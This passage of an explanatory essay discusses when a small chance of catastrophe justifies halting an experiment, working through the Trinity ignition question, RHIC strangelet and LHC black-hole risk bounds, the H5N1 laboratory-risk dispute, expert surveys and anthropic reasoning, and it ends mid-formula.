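# When a small chance of catastrophe justifies stopping an experiment

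## The decision to stop an experiment that might cause a catastrophe

Some experiments carry a remote chance of catastrophe, meaning here an outcome that kills a large share of humanity or permanently ends humanity's control of its future. Whether to run such an experiment first became a serious question in the 1940s. Physicists in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, asked whether the explosion might ignite the Earth's atmosphere. The same question has since come up over particle colliders, research on dangerous pathogens and the training of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, where developers halted or delayed some runs in 2026. The atomic case is a good starting point because physicists have since settled the science and historians know fairly well who calculated what and who decided.

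### Could a bomb ignite the air?

Edward Teller suggested at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942 that a fission bomb might ignite the atmosphere, as Wiescher and Langanke (2024) recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. A fission bomb splits heavy nuclei, and the heat might be enough to make light nuclei fuse, which releases more energy. Air is mostly nitrogen, so if the nitrogen near the bomb fused and made the surrounding nitrogen hot enough to fuse too, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the project's Chicago laboratory. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe, later head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos, worked through the problem and found ignition "just incredibly unlikely", according to a 1991 interview in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity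 and the End of Earth*.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a classified report, LA-602, in August 1946, a year after Trinity, the first test. Bethe remembered the matter as closed well before the test. The three reasoned that burning spreads only if each newly heated region of air gains energy faster than it loses it, so they compared the two rates.

To estimate the energy gained, they used the reaction they feared most, in which two nitrogen nuclei fuse and break up into magnesium and a fast helium nucleus. Nobody had measured how often this happens, so they assumed that nuclei colliding hard enough always react and that every reaction releases the largest plausible amount of energy. To estimate the energy lost, they calculated how fast hot electrons give off X-rays as they pass close to nuclei. Air is transparent to X-rays, so this energy escapes.

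The calculated energy losses were always larger than the gains. The three physicists called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor". It was very large at moderate temperatures but fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at a little over a hundred billion degrees, which they admitted was disquieting. They also argued that no bomb could get the air that hot. The reaction would need a heated sphere of air about 57 metres in radius, and heating it would require completely burning more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material. The Trinity device held about six kilograms of plutonium. Electrons in a fireball that large would also lose energy by scattering light, widening the safety margin further.

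LA-602 concludes that it is "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to spread. But its last page allows for a "distant possibility" that some more complicated kind of burning might sustain itself, and calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge used a purpose-built accelerator to measure the fusion of nitrogen nuclei. Wiescher and Langanke report that this fusion was less likely than Teller and his colleagues had assumed.

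### Three in a million

The safety factor of 1.6 is a ratio of two energy rates under pessimistic assumptions. The argument includes no probability of catastrophe. To calculate one, someone would have had to estimate how likely it was that those assumptions were still not pessimistic enough, and nobody did.

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in a Sunday newspaper supplement. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the key paragraph. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if calculations had shown more than about a three-in-a-million chance that the explosion would vaporise the Earth. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the work continued.

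In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2002), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent looked for the calculation behind Compton's figure and found none. LA-602 contains no estimate of the risk and no results from which anyone could derive one. Kent also asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary. Bethe replied that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

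It is less clear whether Compton said it at all. Kent thinks he did, because Compton never corrected an account that made him look willing to gamble with everyone's life. Bethe thought Buck had misunderstood him. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* notes that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is hard to know how much of the interview took place. Buck's article is also inconsistent, since it quotes Compton as saying that even Nazi slavery would be preferable to a chance of ending mankind, which sounds like a refusal to accept any risk. Later retellings also misstate the figure. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller than Buck's.

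The number is therefore worthless as an estimate of the danger. It may still be a fair measure of how much danger Compton would have accepted, and Kent reads it that way. In Buck's story, the estimated danger falls just under that limit, and so close a match ought to arouse suspicion in any field.

### The parts of the decision

Deciding whether to stop an experiment requires an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, a check on that estimate, and a stopping threshold, which is the probability above which the experiment should not go ahead. Someone then has to choose what to do, and there are more options than running the experiment or stopping it.

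"Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," Bethe wrote in the 1970s. He was right about nitrogen, and even a thousand Trinity tests would not have ignited the atmosphere. But the people deciding in 1945 had no measured fusion rates, so Wiescher and Langanke say that ignition "could not be deemed impossible" at the time. The probability that matters to a decision describes how far the available evidence supports a conclusion, so it can be above zero even for an event later found to be impossible.

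Physicists did check the risk, but all of them were building the bomb. Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's first calculation, and Konopinski then did the work more thoroughly. Kent wants people with no stake in the experiment to debate the risk, and wants the acceptable level agreed in advance. If there was a threshold in 1945, it was in Compton's head, and the public heard of it fourteen years later. By Bethe's account, Compton had not even seen the calculations, so he and the people who did them had never compared his limit with their argument.

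A halt to an experiment is a pause if it has a date or conditions for resuming, and a ban if it has neither. Compton recalled that he and Oppenheimer agreed in 1942 on the need for further experiments to rule out a runaway reaction. A natural condition for a pause would have been to hold no test until somebody had measured how readily nitrogen fuses. That would have meant delay in the middle of a war against an enemy the physicists believed was working on the same weapon.

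The remaining option is to go forward in stages, running a smaller or gentler version first and using the results to decide on the next. Kent thought that Brookhaven, the American laboratory whose collider prompted his paper, could have done this by carefully testing the new physics before running the full experiment. Staging works only if the early steps are safer than the later ones and informative about them. Bomb tests met the second condition poorly. Yields grew from about 20 kilotons at Trinity to 50 megatons in the Soviet test of 1961, a factor of 2,500, and each increase reduced the estimated safety margin. Testing under water also changed the material surrounding the explosion. Before the first underwater test, in 1946, the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe to ask whether the sea might ignite. Earlier explosions had not ignited the air, but that only partly answered his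 question.

### Expected value

Setting a threshold requires weighing a small chance of an enormous loss against a likely gain. The usual tool is expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose an experiment has a 99 percent chance of saving 100 lives and a 1 percent chance of costing 5,000. Its expected value is 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 5,000, or 49 lives saved. If the possible loss rises to 20,000 lives, the result is 99 − 200, or 101 lives lost. The probabilities are the same in both cases, but only the first experiment has a positive expected value, so whether a chance of catastrophe is small enough to accept depends on how much could be gained or lost.

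About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so Compton's figure of three in a million gives roughly 6,900 expected deaths. That is an average weighted by probability, and the most likely number of deaths from ignition was always zero. The Second World War killed more than 20,000 people a day on average, so by this count alone, the risk might have been worth taking if it brought peace a day sooner. But the count leaves out everyone who would have been born later, and ignition, unlike the war, would have prevented all of them from existing.

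### Bounds and estimates

Compton's number had the form of a risk estimate, which gives the probability of a catastrophe. Much of the evidence about unprecedented dangers yields only a risk bound, a weaker result that sets an upper limit on that probability. For instance, physicists have derived bounds for colliders from the fact that cosmic rays have not destroyed the Moon. Kent points out that such reasoning starts from the absence of something a larger risk would have produced. It rules out high probabilities but leaves open all lower ones, including zero.

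People misread bounds in both directions. Critics may quote "less than one in 50 million" as an estimate of the risk, and defenders may treat it as proof of safety, though it is consistent with any risk up to that size. Kent proposes that the decision-maker suppose the true probability equals the bound and ask whether the experiment should still go ahead. If so, the bound is enough to justify proceeding. If not, the case for proceeding needs a further argument, such as a theoretical reason to think the mechanism impossible.

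*AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reported that AI researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent, 20 percent and sometimes far higher. Ten percent is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. But the researchers' odds are personal judgements, with no calculation behind them like the energy balance in LA-602, so the gap reflects a difference in methods as well as in dangers.

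### Risk that builds up over time

A bomb test is over in moments, but some activities remain dangerous for as long as they continue. For these, a probability of catastrophe means little unless it covers a stated period. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet.

To get from a hazard rate to a probability, divide the period into many short intervals. The chance of surviving the whole period is the product of the chances of surviving each interval. As the intervals get shorter, that product approaches e^(−H), where H, the cumulative hazard, is the hazard rate added up over the period. The probability of catastrophe is therefore

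P = 1 − e^(−H).

At 1 percent a month for a year, H is 0.12 and P is about 11 percent. P is slightly lower than the 12 percent we get by adding the monthly risks, because addition also counts the risk in months after a catastrophe has already happened. The gap widens with time. After five years at the same rate, H is 0.6 and P is 45 percent, and after ten years, H is 1.2 and P is 70 percent. When H is very small, P and H are practically equal.

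When the danger changes over time, H can be added up across the periods. If better safeguards halve the rate after six months, H for the year is 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.09, and the probability of a catastrophe falls from 11 percent to about 8.6 percent. The same method can be used to calculate the benefit of a delay that allows such safeguards to be put in place.

The formula needs care when the danger depends on a fixed but unknown fact, such as whether nitrogen can sustain burning under a given kind of explosion. If it cannot, a hundred identical explosions are as harmless as one. Most of the risk therefore comes from the first test, and from the first test of anything substantially different, rather than accumulating with every test as a monthly hazard does with every month.

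### Why trial and error cannot settle it

Engineers have learned much of what they know about danger by investigating failures, such as burst boilers and aircraft crashes, and improving the next design. This method requires someone to survive and make the correction. A catastrophe of the kind defined here would leave no one to do that, so the only experiments anyone can ever study are those that did not cause one.

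An experiment that ends safely provides little evidence that it was safe to run. Suppose an observer before the Trinity test was evenly divided between two views, that igniting the atmosphere was impossible and that it had a one-in-ten chance of happening. Even on the second view, the atmosphere would survive nine times out of ten, so the test's success should have raised the observer's confidence that ignition was impossible only from 50 percent to about 53 percent. Yet a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone is more than 30,000 times the risk Compton was supposedly willing to accept. The good outcome could not show that the decision had been sound. That required measurements of how nitrogen nuclei behave, which were available only from experiments that put nobody at risk.

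## How to estimate the probability of something that has never happened

An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting houses and fires, but a catastrophe that has never happened leaves no cases to count. Its probability has to be estimated from physical theory, natural events that resemble the experiment, earlier trials that ended safely, records of smaller accidents, or expert opinion. These kinds of evidence differ greatly in how small a probability they can support. Safe trials rarely justify a figure below one in a few thousand, while the survival of distant stars can justify figures below one in a billion, if the physics used to compare them with the experiment is right.

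### A chain of necessary conditions

In 1999 Brookhaven was preparing to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei at nearly the speed of light. Some people worried that the collisions might produce a "killer strangelet". Ordinary nuclei consist of up and down quarks. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that also contains many strange quarks. If it had a negative charge, it would attract and absorb positively charged nuclei, and it might keep growing until it had consumed the Earth. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless because it would repel nuclei.

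Kent breaks the scenario into five conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Stable strange matter exists.
2. Strangelets with a negative charge can be stable.
3. RHIC's collisions can produce negative strangelets that last long enough to do harm.
4. Such a strangelet survives the further collisions that bring it to rest in the surrounding matter.
5. It then fuses with nuclei in a runaway reaction that consumes the Earth.

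The probability of catastrophe is the probability of the first condition multiplied by the probability of each later condition given the ones before it. Kent thinks the last two conditions would be plausible if the first three were true, so they hardly reduce the product, and almost all the reassurance has to come from the first three.

Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Jaffe and Busza, to review the danger. Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, gives reasons for doubting each condition. Searches have found no stable strange matter. Theory suggests that small lumps of it would fall apart and that the most stable kind would have a positive charge. A strangelet is also cold and dense, while the debris of a heavy-ion collision is extremely hot, so physicists have compared making one there to making an ice cube in a furnace.

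These conditions are not independent. Stronger forces between quarks would push the charge of strange matter towards the negative, which makes the second condition more likely. They would also tend to break strange matter apart, which makes the first less likely. Multiplying separate estimates for the two would therefore overstate the danger. Other links between the conditions would lead multiplication to understate it. For example, all the estimates rely on the theory of the strong nuclear force, which physicists can apply only roughly to matter of this kind, and one mistake in applying it could mean that several conditions are more likely than estimated.

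Jaffe and colleagues could estimate the probability of the third condition from older collision experiments, in which each additional proton or neutron made a nucleus about 50 times rarer. They assumed that each strange quark would make a strangelet another five times rarer. A typical dangerous strangelet, with the mass of about 20 protons and a charge of −1, would contain 22 strange quarks. Collisions easily make nuclei of two particles, so the estimate multiplies 18 factors of 50, one for each remaining particle, by 22 factors of five. This gives about one strangelet in 10^46 collisions. RHIC was due to make 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years, which puts the chance of producing one at about 2 × 10^−35.

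A number that small is very sensitive to its inputs. The data also allowed a factor of about 33 for each strange quark instead of five, which would make the answer 10^18 times smaller, so five was the cautious choice. But physicists designed the model for ordinary nuclei, and it leaves out a second, more speculative way of making strangelets. Jaffe and colleagues gave arguments against that possibility but no comparable calculation.

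The probabilities of most conditions in a chain like this can't be calculated, so they come from expert opinion. If physicists give each of the first three conditions one chance in a hundred, the product is one in a million. To get a much lower product, they would have to defend a far smaller probability for at least one condition. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, observes that researchers often drop a hypothesis with at best a 1 percent chance of being right. That is sensible in ordinary science, but it gives them little practice in distinguishing a probability of one in a hundred from one in a million.

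### Natural versions of the experiment

Cosmic rays, which are fast nuclei from space, have been hitting the Moon for about five billion years. The Moon has no atmosphere to stop them and its surface contains a good deal of iron, so a huge number of heavy nuclei have collided there. Suppose N of these collisions resemble RHIC's, and each has a probability p of producing a dangerous strangelet. The expected number of dangerous strangelets is then Np. The Moon still exists, so Np cannot be much more than one, and p cannot be much more than 1/N. Multiplying 1/N by RHIC's 2 × 10^11 collisions gives a risk bound for the whole experiment.

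It is hard to decide which natural collisions resemble those at RHIC. RHIC collides gold nuclei, and nuclei that heavy are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays. A cosmic ray also strikes a nucleus at rest, so a strangelet created on the Moon would move fast and might break up before it stopped. RHIC's two beams meet head-on with equal energy, so a strangelet created there could be almost stationary. To allow for this difference, Jaffe and colleagues assumed that a lunar strangelet was a million times less likely to survive than one at RHIC. They then calculated bounds for four kinds of lunar collision, two of them at the lower energy of the AGS, an older Brookhaven accelerator.

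| Lunar collisions accepted as a substitute | Energy | Effective number | Bound on the risk from ten years of RHIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron | AGS | 10^22 | 2 in 100 billion |
| Iron on iron | RHIC | 2 × 10^16 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron | AGS | 10^17 | 2 in a million |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron | RHIC | 2 × 10^11 | None |

Jaffe and colleagues preferred the first row because theory suggests that strangelets form more readily at lower energies, and because they considered iron heavy enough. If the comparison must use gold-like nuclei at RHIC's own energy, the Moon's survival is no evidence of safety.

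Even the first three bounds are weaker than they look. In the 2015 version of his critique, Kent points out that all three correspond to an expected number of one dangerous strangelet on the Moon. He also corrects the second bound from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100,000. When the expected number is one, the chance of getting none is e^−1, or 37 percent, so the Moon would have had a reasonable chance of surviving even if the true risk were as high as the bound.

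Kent suspects that the physicists were too comfortable at first because they were confused about exponents. On the figures in the second row, if RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, about 100,000 dangerous strangelets should have formed on the Moon, and its chance of survival would have been e^−100,000. The Moon's survival therefore rules out near-certain disaster. But if the risk at RHIC were 1 in 100,000, the exponent would also be divided by 100,000, and the Moon's chance of survival would be e^−1, or about 37 percent.

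Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, assumed the worst case for speed, that strangelets form only at rest relative to the colliding pair. None created on the Moon would then survive, so all the lunar bounds disappear. They therefore looked at cosmic rays that hit each other in space. Occasionally two meet almost head-on with almost equal energy, as the beams do at RHIC, and any strangelet they produced would be slow.

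Dar and colleagues counted only lead nuclei, which are close to gold in mass, and only collisions above RHIC's energy. If p is again the probability that a collision produces a strangelet, ten billion years of such collisions would leave 10^−41 × p strangelets in each cubic centimetre of space. A star like the Sun forms from the gas in about 10^57 cubic centimetres, so it would contain about 10^16 × p strangelets. They assumed that a single strangelet would be enough to destroy the star in an explosion like a supernova. In a ten-billion-year-old galaxy of 25 billion stars, this would add 2.5 × 10^16 × p explosions a year.

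Astronomers see fewer than about five supernovas per thousand years in a typical galaxy, and they would have noticed if a new kind had increased that rate by half. Any extra explosions must therefore occur less than 0.0025 times a year, which makes p less than 10^−19 and the ten-year risk at RHIC less than 2 in 100 million. If strangelets consume stars too slowly to cause explosions, the contaminated stars would still shine too brightly, and the most pessimistic version of the calculation gives a bound of 2 in a million.

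This argument also has gaps. A strangelet that lasted longer than a ten-millionth of a second, but much less than the millions of years a star takes to form, would decay harmlessly in space but still have time to start a runaway reaction at RHIC. Kent adds that strangelets might become harmless when they absorb hydrogen, which is most of what they would meet in space, but grow when they absorb the heavier nuclei found on Earth. Jaffe and colleagues, however, thought Dar and colleagues far too cautious. They tightened the bound from supernovas to about 10^−21 by using iron as a substitute for gold and including collisions at lower energies. Both bounds use the same astronomical record, and they differ by a factor of 20 trillion entirely because of assumptions about which collisions can make strangelets.

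The comparison is much more straightforward for vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and a violent enough collision might tip a tiny region into a lower one. That region would then expand at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. In *Vacuum Stability*, Hut describes how he and Martin Rees estimated in 1983 how many high-energy collisions had already happened in our past light cone, the part of space and time from which light could have reached us. For iron nuclei at RHIC's energy, the number is around 10^47. From this, Jaffe and colleagues derived a bound on the probability of 2 × 10^−36, or 2 × 10^−26 if only gold-like nuclei count.

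A bubble of new vacuum would reach us however fast the particles that started it were moving, so nothing has to slow down or survive in this case. There is also a separate theoretical reason for confidence. According to *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (2023), the smallest disturbance that could start the decay in the standard theory of particles involves about a thousand Higgs bosons at once, and a collision between a few particles is extremely unlikely to produce that.

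The Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European laboratory, raised the possibility of creating microscopic black holes. Physicists expect any such hole to evaporate almost instantly through Hawking radiation, but nobody has observed this. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes how the safety case changed as theory developed, from assurances in 1999 that proved substantially mistaken, to a 2003 report that relied on evaporation, to a more complex argument in 2008.

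*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) estimates that cosmic rays have carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth, a billion on the Sun and 10^31 in the visible universe. But a black hole from a cosmic-ray collision would be moving at nearly the speed of light, while one from the LHC might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. The fast one would still stop inside the Earth or the Sun if it had an electric charge, but a neutral one could pass straight through both. The survival of the Earth and the Sun therefore would not show that a neutral black hole made at the LHC would be harmless.

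*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) closed this gap using white dwarfs, which are burnt-out stars with the mass of the Sun and the size of the Earth. Many are dense enough to stop even a neutral black hole. The LHC could make black holes only if space had extra dimensions that strengthened gravity at short distances. The danger depends on the distance at which gravity returns to normal. Giddings and Mangano assumed that a black hole would grow as fast as possible inside the Earth and as slowly as possible inside a star.

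If gravity returns to normal within about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), a black hole inside the Earth would take longer to do damage than the Sun's remaining lifetime. If it returns to normal only beyond about 15 ångströms, black holes would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can see, some of them more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so no dangerous case remains. Like the energy balance in LA-602, the result includes no probability.

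### Trials without failure

The simplest evidence is a run of trials in which nothing went wrong. Suppose that each trial has the same probability p of disaster and that the trials are independent. The chance of n safe trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a clean record is unlikely, and the usual convention is to reject any value of p that gives the record less than a 5 percent chance. The largest value that remains satisfies

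(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. A surgeon with 300 operations and no deaths can say with 95 percent confidence that the death rate is below 1 percent. The lunar bounds follow the same logic at a lower confidence level. They assume at most one expected strangelet, but 95 percent confidence requires allowing for three, so the bounds have to be tripled to reach that level.

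The rule requires three billion trials without a disaster to establish that a risk is below one in a billion, which would take about eight million years at one trial a day. The nuclear powers have carried out a little over 2,000 test explosions, but these were not independent trials of the same thing. If they had been, the rule would put the chance of igniting the atmosphere below about 1 in 700 per test.

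Particle physics experiments provide more trials, but even those can be too few. Experiments at the AGS looked for strangelets and found none, which implied that fewer than about one in a billion collisions produced one. Jaffe and colleagues did not use this as evidence that RHIC was safe. RHIC was expected to produce 2 × 10^11 collisions, so a rate of one in a billion would have meant 200 strangelets.

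The 3/n figure is an upper limit, so using it as the estimate in a further calculation can mislead. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that using 95 percent limits to be conservative can backfire in this way, and recommends starting from whatever else is known about the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that the pessimism compounds when probabilities are combined.

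Suppose a disaster needs two safeguards to fail independently, and each has worked 100 times out of 100. The 3/n limit is 3 percent for each safeguard, and multiplying the two limits gives 9 in 10,000. A common alternative is to treat every failure rate as equally likely before the trials begin, which gives an average estimate of 1/(n + 2) after n successes. This is just under 1 percent for each safeguard and about 1 in 10,000 for both. The first answer is about nine times the second, although the evidence is the same. Someone comparing two risks could easily rank them wrongly by using the limit for one and the average for the other.

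### Accident rates multiplied along an event tree

Some catastrophes would begin with an accident common enough that its frequency can be measured. An engineer can estimate the probability of such a catastrophe by drawing an event tree, which starts with the accident and branches wherever things could get worse or stop, and multiplying the probabilities along the path to disaster. This method became central to a dispute over influenza research after two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, led one of the teams. Critics feared that an infected laboratory worker might start a pandemic.

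*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, 2014) multiplies the chance that a laboratory worker is infected by the chance that the infection then spreads widely. American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, had reported four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. Simulations of flu outbreaks suggested that one infected worker would set off widespread transmission between 5 and 60 percent of the time. The combined chance is roughly 0.01 to 0.1 percent per laboratory-year. Using a range of assumptions about how many people such a virus would infect and kill, the paper estimates between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

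Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, responded by calculating the risk from his own laboratory. He concluded that the laboratory would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years, or about 3 × 10^−11 a year. That is three million to thirty million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's range.

The gap is too wide for any single input to explain, and Fouchier reduced both the infection rate and the chance that an infection would spread. If he had accepted a 5 percent chance of spread, he would have needed a rate of less than one infection every 1.6 billion years to reach his result. If he had accepted the American infection rate, he would have needed a chance of spread of about one in 66 million. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the average record of many laboratories, while Fouchier adjusted for the extra containment in Rotterdam, vaccinated and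 trained staff, and the antiviral drugs and quarantine that would follow a known exposure.

Fouchier was right that an average over many laboratories may not describe a particularly careful one. None of the four American infections was with influenza, and four is a small count. Four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a rate of anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.5 percent a year. This tenfold range is small compared with the factor of millions in dispute.

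Most of the gap depends on whether one can multiply the safeguards' effects. Six precautions that each cut the risk tenfold reduce it a millionfold, but only if they fail independently, and the failures that matter most may not be independent. If a worker does not notice a torn glove, for example, nobody will know to offer the drugs or order the quarantine, so one oversight defeats several safeguards. The evidence for each factor is also limited. A laboratory that has worked for ten years without an infection can use the 3/n rule, in its exact form because n is small, to claim an infection rate below roughly 26 percent a year. That bound is far too high to support an estimate of one in a million.

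An event tree can support probability estimates somewhat smaller than the rates people have observed. Lipsitch and Inglesby started with an observed rate of 1 in 500 and reached an estimate of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 by adding one step, which had some support from simulations of real epidemics. To support his result, Fouchier would have needed data on how often the safeguards fail together, and a few decades could not have provided enough.

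### Asking experts

When there is no theory to calculate with and no record to count, the remaining option is to ask experts. Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) did this for vacuum decay in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*. They identified 105 suitable researchers and received 20 replies. Their first question was how likely it is that our vacuum is metastable, meaning that it could decay into a lower-energy state. The average answer was 45.6 percent.

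Of the twenty physicists, seven answered between 0 and 10 percent, seven answered between 70 and 95 percent, and six chose 50 percent. Many of those six explained that they meant the answer was unknowable. Most respondents agreed that the standard theory of particle physics predicts a metastable vacuum, but they disagreed over whether to trust the theory at energies far beyond anything physicists have tested.

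The second question was whether arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger the decay if the vacuum is metastable. Eleven of the 20 respondents answered zero, and several of them argued that the early universe or later natural events would already have triggered it. Five answered between 90 and 100 percent, on the grounds that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could do anything the laws of physics allow. The survey's overall estimate therefore depends on which average is used. The median was zero and the reported mean was 18.8 percent, though the five highest answers alone would make the mean at least 22.5 percent.

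Stone and colleagues stress that the survey has no bearing on the safety of existing or planned colliders, which have nothing like the technology in the question. Some physicists declined to take part because they feared journalists would apply its results to those colliders anyway. The researchers suspect the same fear led some respondents to give lower answers, probably without realising it. This problem is common in expert surveys about catastrophes because the people who know most about an experiment often have a stake in whether it continues.

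Structured methods are meant to correct for some of this. In Roger Cooke's method, experts first answer questions in their field whose answers the organisers can check, and those who judge their own uncertainty well get more weight in the final estimate. Forecasting tournaments similarly score people on predictions that can soon be checked. Both methods can show who is reliable about ordinary probabilities.

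It is hard to tell from track records which forecasters are reliable about tiny probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives each of many events a one-in-a-thousand chance. To confirm with 95 percent confidence that such events are at least that rare, someone would need to check about 3,000 of these forecasts and find that none came true. For one-in-a-million forecasts, the number is three million. A good forecaster's "one in a million" may therefore be no better tested than anyone else's. Expert judgement is more reliable when it estimates one condition that the catastrophe depends on, such as whether strange matter is stable, where the probability may well be between 1 and 99 percent.

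### Survivor bias

Much of the evidence so far consists of things that survived. If the people making the estimate are among the survivors, that evidence may be weaker than it seems, because they could not have observed the outcome in which they died. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this problem in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). "Anthropic" refers here to the conditions under which observers exist.

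They illustrate it with a simple model. Suppose that a certain kind of disaster had a probability P of happening at some time in the past, and that our ancestors would have survived it with probability Q. Observers exist today either because the disaster did not happen, with probability 1 − P, or because it happened and their ancestors lived through it, with probability P × Q. The share of observers who find the disaster in their past is therefore

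PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If P is 50 percent and Q is 10 percent, this comes to 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9 percent. Observers who took the historical record at face value would underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. As Q approaches zero, so does the chance that surviving observers will find the disaster in their record, however probable it was. On this view, the historical record is least informative about the disasters that were most likely to kill us if they happened.

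This affects some collider bounds more than others. A supernova in another galaxy or the death of a distant white dwarf would have done us no harm, so astronomers could have seen large numbers of them if the dangerous physics were real. The Moon's survival is less independent of our own. If it had turned into strange matter with the violent release of energy that Dar and colleagues describe for a planet, the Earth would almost certainly have become lifeless. Hut and Rees's bound on vacuum decay is fully affected, because a bubble anywhere in our past light cone would have left nobody to notice it.

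In *Is a doomsday catastrophe likely?* (2005), Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom got around the problem by using the date when the Earth formed. Suppose that vacuum decay, or some other natural process that sterilises whole regions of space, has a constant hazard rate r. The chance that a region is still intact at time t is then e^(−rt), so places where a planet could form and produce observers become rarer over time. If r were high, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early.

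If such events happened once every 100 million years on average, a region would have a chance of e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000, of lasting another billion years. If planets also formed at a steady rate, observers on planets that formed eight billion years after the Big Bang would outnumber those on planets that formed at nine billion years by 22,000 to one. The Earth formed at about nine billion years. Koberlein explains in *doomsday scenario* that such a late date would be very surprising if the universe were dangerous. Tegmark and Bostrom combined the Earth's formation date with estimates of when planets formed across the universe and concluded, with 99.9 percent confidence, that such events happen no more than about once every 1.1 billion years.

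That bound on natural events also limits the risk from a collider. Ellis and colleagues estimate that cosmic rays have produced the equivalent of a billion LHC programmes on the Sun in 4.5 billion years, or one every four and a half years. If such collisions could trigger vacuum decay, those on the Sun would do so at an average rate of at most once per 1.1 billion years. Each programme therefore carries a risk of at most about 4 in a billion, and counting collisions on other stars makes the figure far smaller. The argument assumes that our planet's age is like a random draw from the ages of all inhabited planets. It also doesn't apply to dangers that have no natural counterpart, such as an engineered virus.

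Some philosophers deny that the anthropic shadow exists. Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that our inability to observe our own extinction does not bias estimates from the historical record. The disagreement depends on whether our existence counts as evidence. For example, two equally plausible views of the past might give life on Earth a 1 percent and a 99 percent chance of lasting until now. If our existence is evidence like any other, it favours the safer view by 99 to 1. If it is not evidence, because we could only ever have found ourselves alive, the odds stay even.

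The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad supports the first answer. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could not have observed being hit, but he still has excellent reason to think that they missed on purpose. The Trinity test closely resembles this story. The observers were alive beforehand and the test could have killed them, so its safe outcome was weak evidence that the atmosphere could not burn.

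The story fits less well for dangers that came before there were any people. The prisoner existed before the shots and could have expected to die, but nobody was around to wonder whether an asteroid or a bubble of new vacuum would prevent humans from evolving. Whether our existence is evidence about those dangers depends on whether people should think a hypothesis more likely simply because it makes their own existence more likely. Philosophers have not settled this question. Depending on the answer, the Earth's long survival is either strong evidence of safety or almost none.

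## How to check the estimate

When physicists calculate that an experiment has less than one chance in a billion of destroying the Earth, their result depends on their reasoning being right. They may have made an arithmetic error, left something out of the model or trusted a theory that later proves false. Whoever decides whether to run the experiment needs a probability that allows for such mistakes, because when the calculated risk is very small, the chance of a mistake can matter more than the calculated figure.

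### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. "Not A" is argument failure, meaning that the reasoning contains an error in theory, model or calculation. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

A risk calculation supplies only P(X given A). Suppose that it comes to one in a billion, that arguments of this quality fail one time in a thousand, and that the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if this one fails. The formula gives

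P(X) = 10^−9 × 0.999 + 10^−3 × 10^−3 ≈ 1.001 × 10^−6,

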